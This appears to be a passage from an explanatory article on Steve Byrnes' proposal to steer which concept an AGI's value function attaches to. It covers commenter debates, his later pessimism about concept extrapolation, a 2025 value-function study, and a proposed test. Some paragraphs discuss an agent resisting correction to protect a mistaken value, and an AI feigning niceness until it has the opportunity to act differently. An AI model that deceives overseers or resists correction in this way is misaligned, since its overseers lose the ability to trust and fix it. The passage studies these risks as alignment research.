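One commenter replied that people make this mistake all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their muscles look bigger, and some people who value "peace and harmony" avoid necessary arguments and make conflicts worse. On this view, an agent can value only what it can perceive or represent. If it mistakes the paper circle for the moon, its present values will lead it to protect the paper and resist correction.

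Byrnes accepted in his reply that his plan could fail in three ways. The designer might assign value to the wrong concept. The AGI might have the right long-term desires but act on conflicting short-term ones. It might also act on the right desires but misunderstand the consequences.

The commenter doubted that these categories were so distinct, giving the example of someone who enjoys a burrito and is then ill for hours. That person may have wanted the wrong thing, thought only about the short term or failed to predict the result. Byrnes explained that his plan differs from human learning, in which rewards and punishments continually change what people want. He would edit the AGI's desires mainly once, so he wants them to be good before the AGI can cause serious harm, because regret afterward would be too late.

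Another commenter suggested that an AI's good behaviour might sustain itself, even if the underlying system had other tendencies. For instance, the AI might prepare training data that encouraged the same behaviour in its successor. Byrnes objected that an AI pretending to be nice could behave exactly like a sincerely nice one until it had an opportunity to behave differently. Good behaviour alone therefore wouldn't confirm that the designer had put the value on the right concept.

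By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about his plan. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he places it at the extreme under-sculpting end of the range. His main concern is concept extrapolation, or how an agent applies a concept to situations unlike those in which it learned it. New technology could create a choice that fits some associations of "human flourishing" and conflicts with others. The AGI might settle the conflict almost at random, do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones that have no value.

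Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own moral feelings, so their answer seems right to them. An AGI without similar feelings would have only its learned associations to go on. He considers looking for a precise concept that avoids this problem, but doesn't know of one that would be precise in every possible future, safe for an AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful against other dangerous AGIs.

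A commenter on that post was more optimistic, because current language models can already reason about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions and humans learn much of their morality from culture. Few people before the eighteenth century objected to slavery, for example, so innate compassion can't explain modern views by itself. An AGI might learn to extend moral ideas in a similar way. Byrnes had argued in the post that language models cope well with strange scenarios partly because their training text contains so much science fiction, and that a truly new situation would be a harder test. He tends to expect severe failures but admits he has no crisp argument for how severe they would be.

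### A direct test on a value function

Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, fitted a linear or quadratic value function to interpretable features of the state, then used it for potential-based reward shaping. In Taxi-v3, a small game about collecting and delivering passengers, this made training more stable and faster to converge than a standard deep Q-learning agent. The fitted function also identified having a passenger in the taxi as an important subgoal. Kim and colleagues examined which features had gained value, but they did not choose a feature in advance and try to make value attach to it.

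None of the experiments above directs credit to a chosen concept in a reinforcement learning agent's value function and then checks whether it stays there. To test this in the key-and-door example, the designer could train an agent with yellow keys while allowing only the "key" feature to gain value, then measure the values of grey keys and of yellow objects that open nothing. If the agent valued only the keys, the designer could unfreeze "yellow", start rewarding yellow objects whether or not they were keys, and measure how quickly value moved to "yellow".
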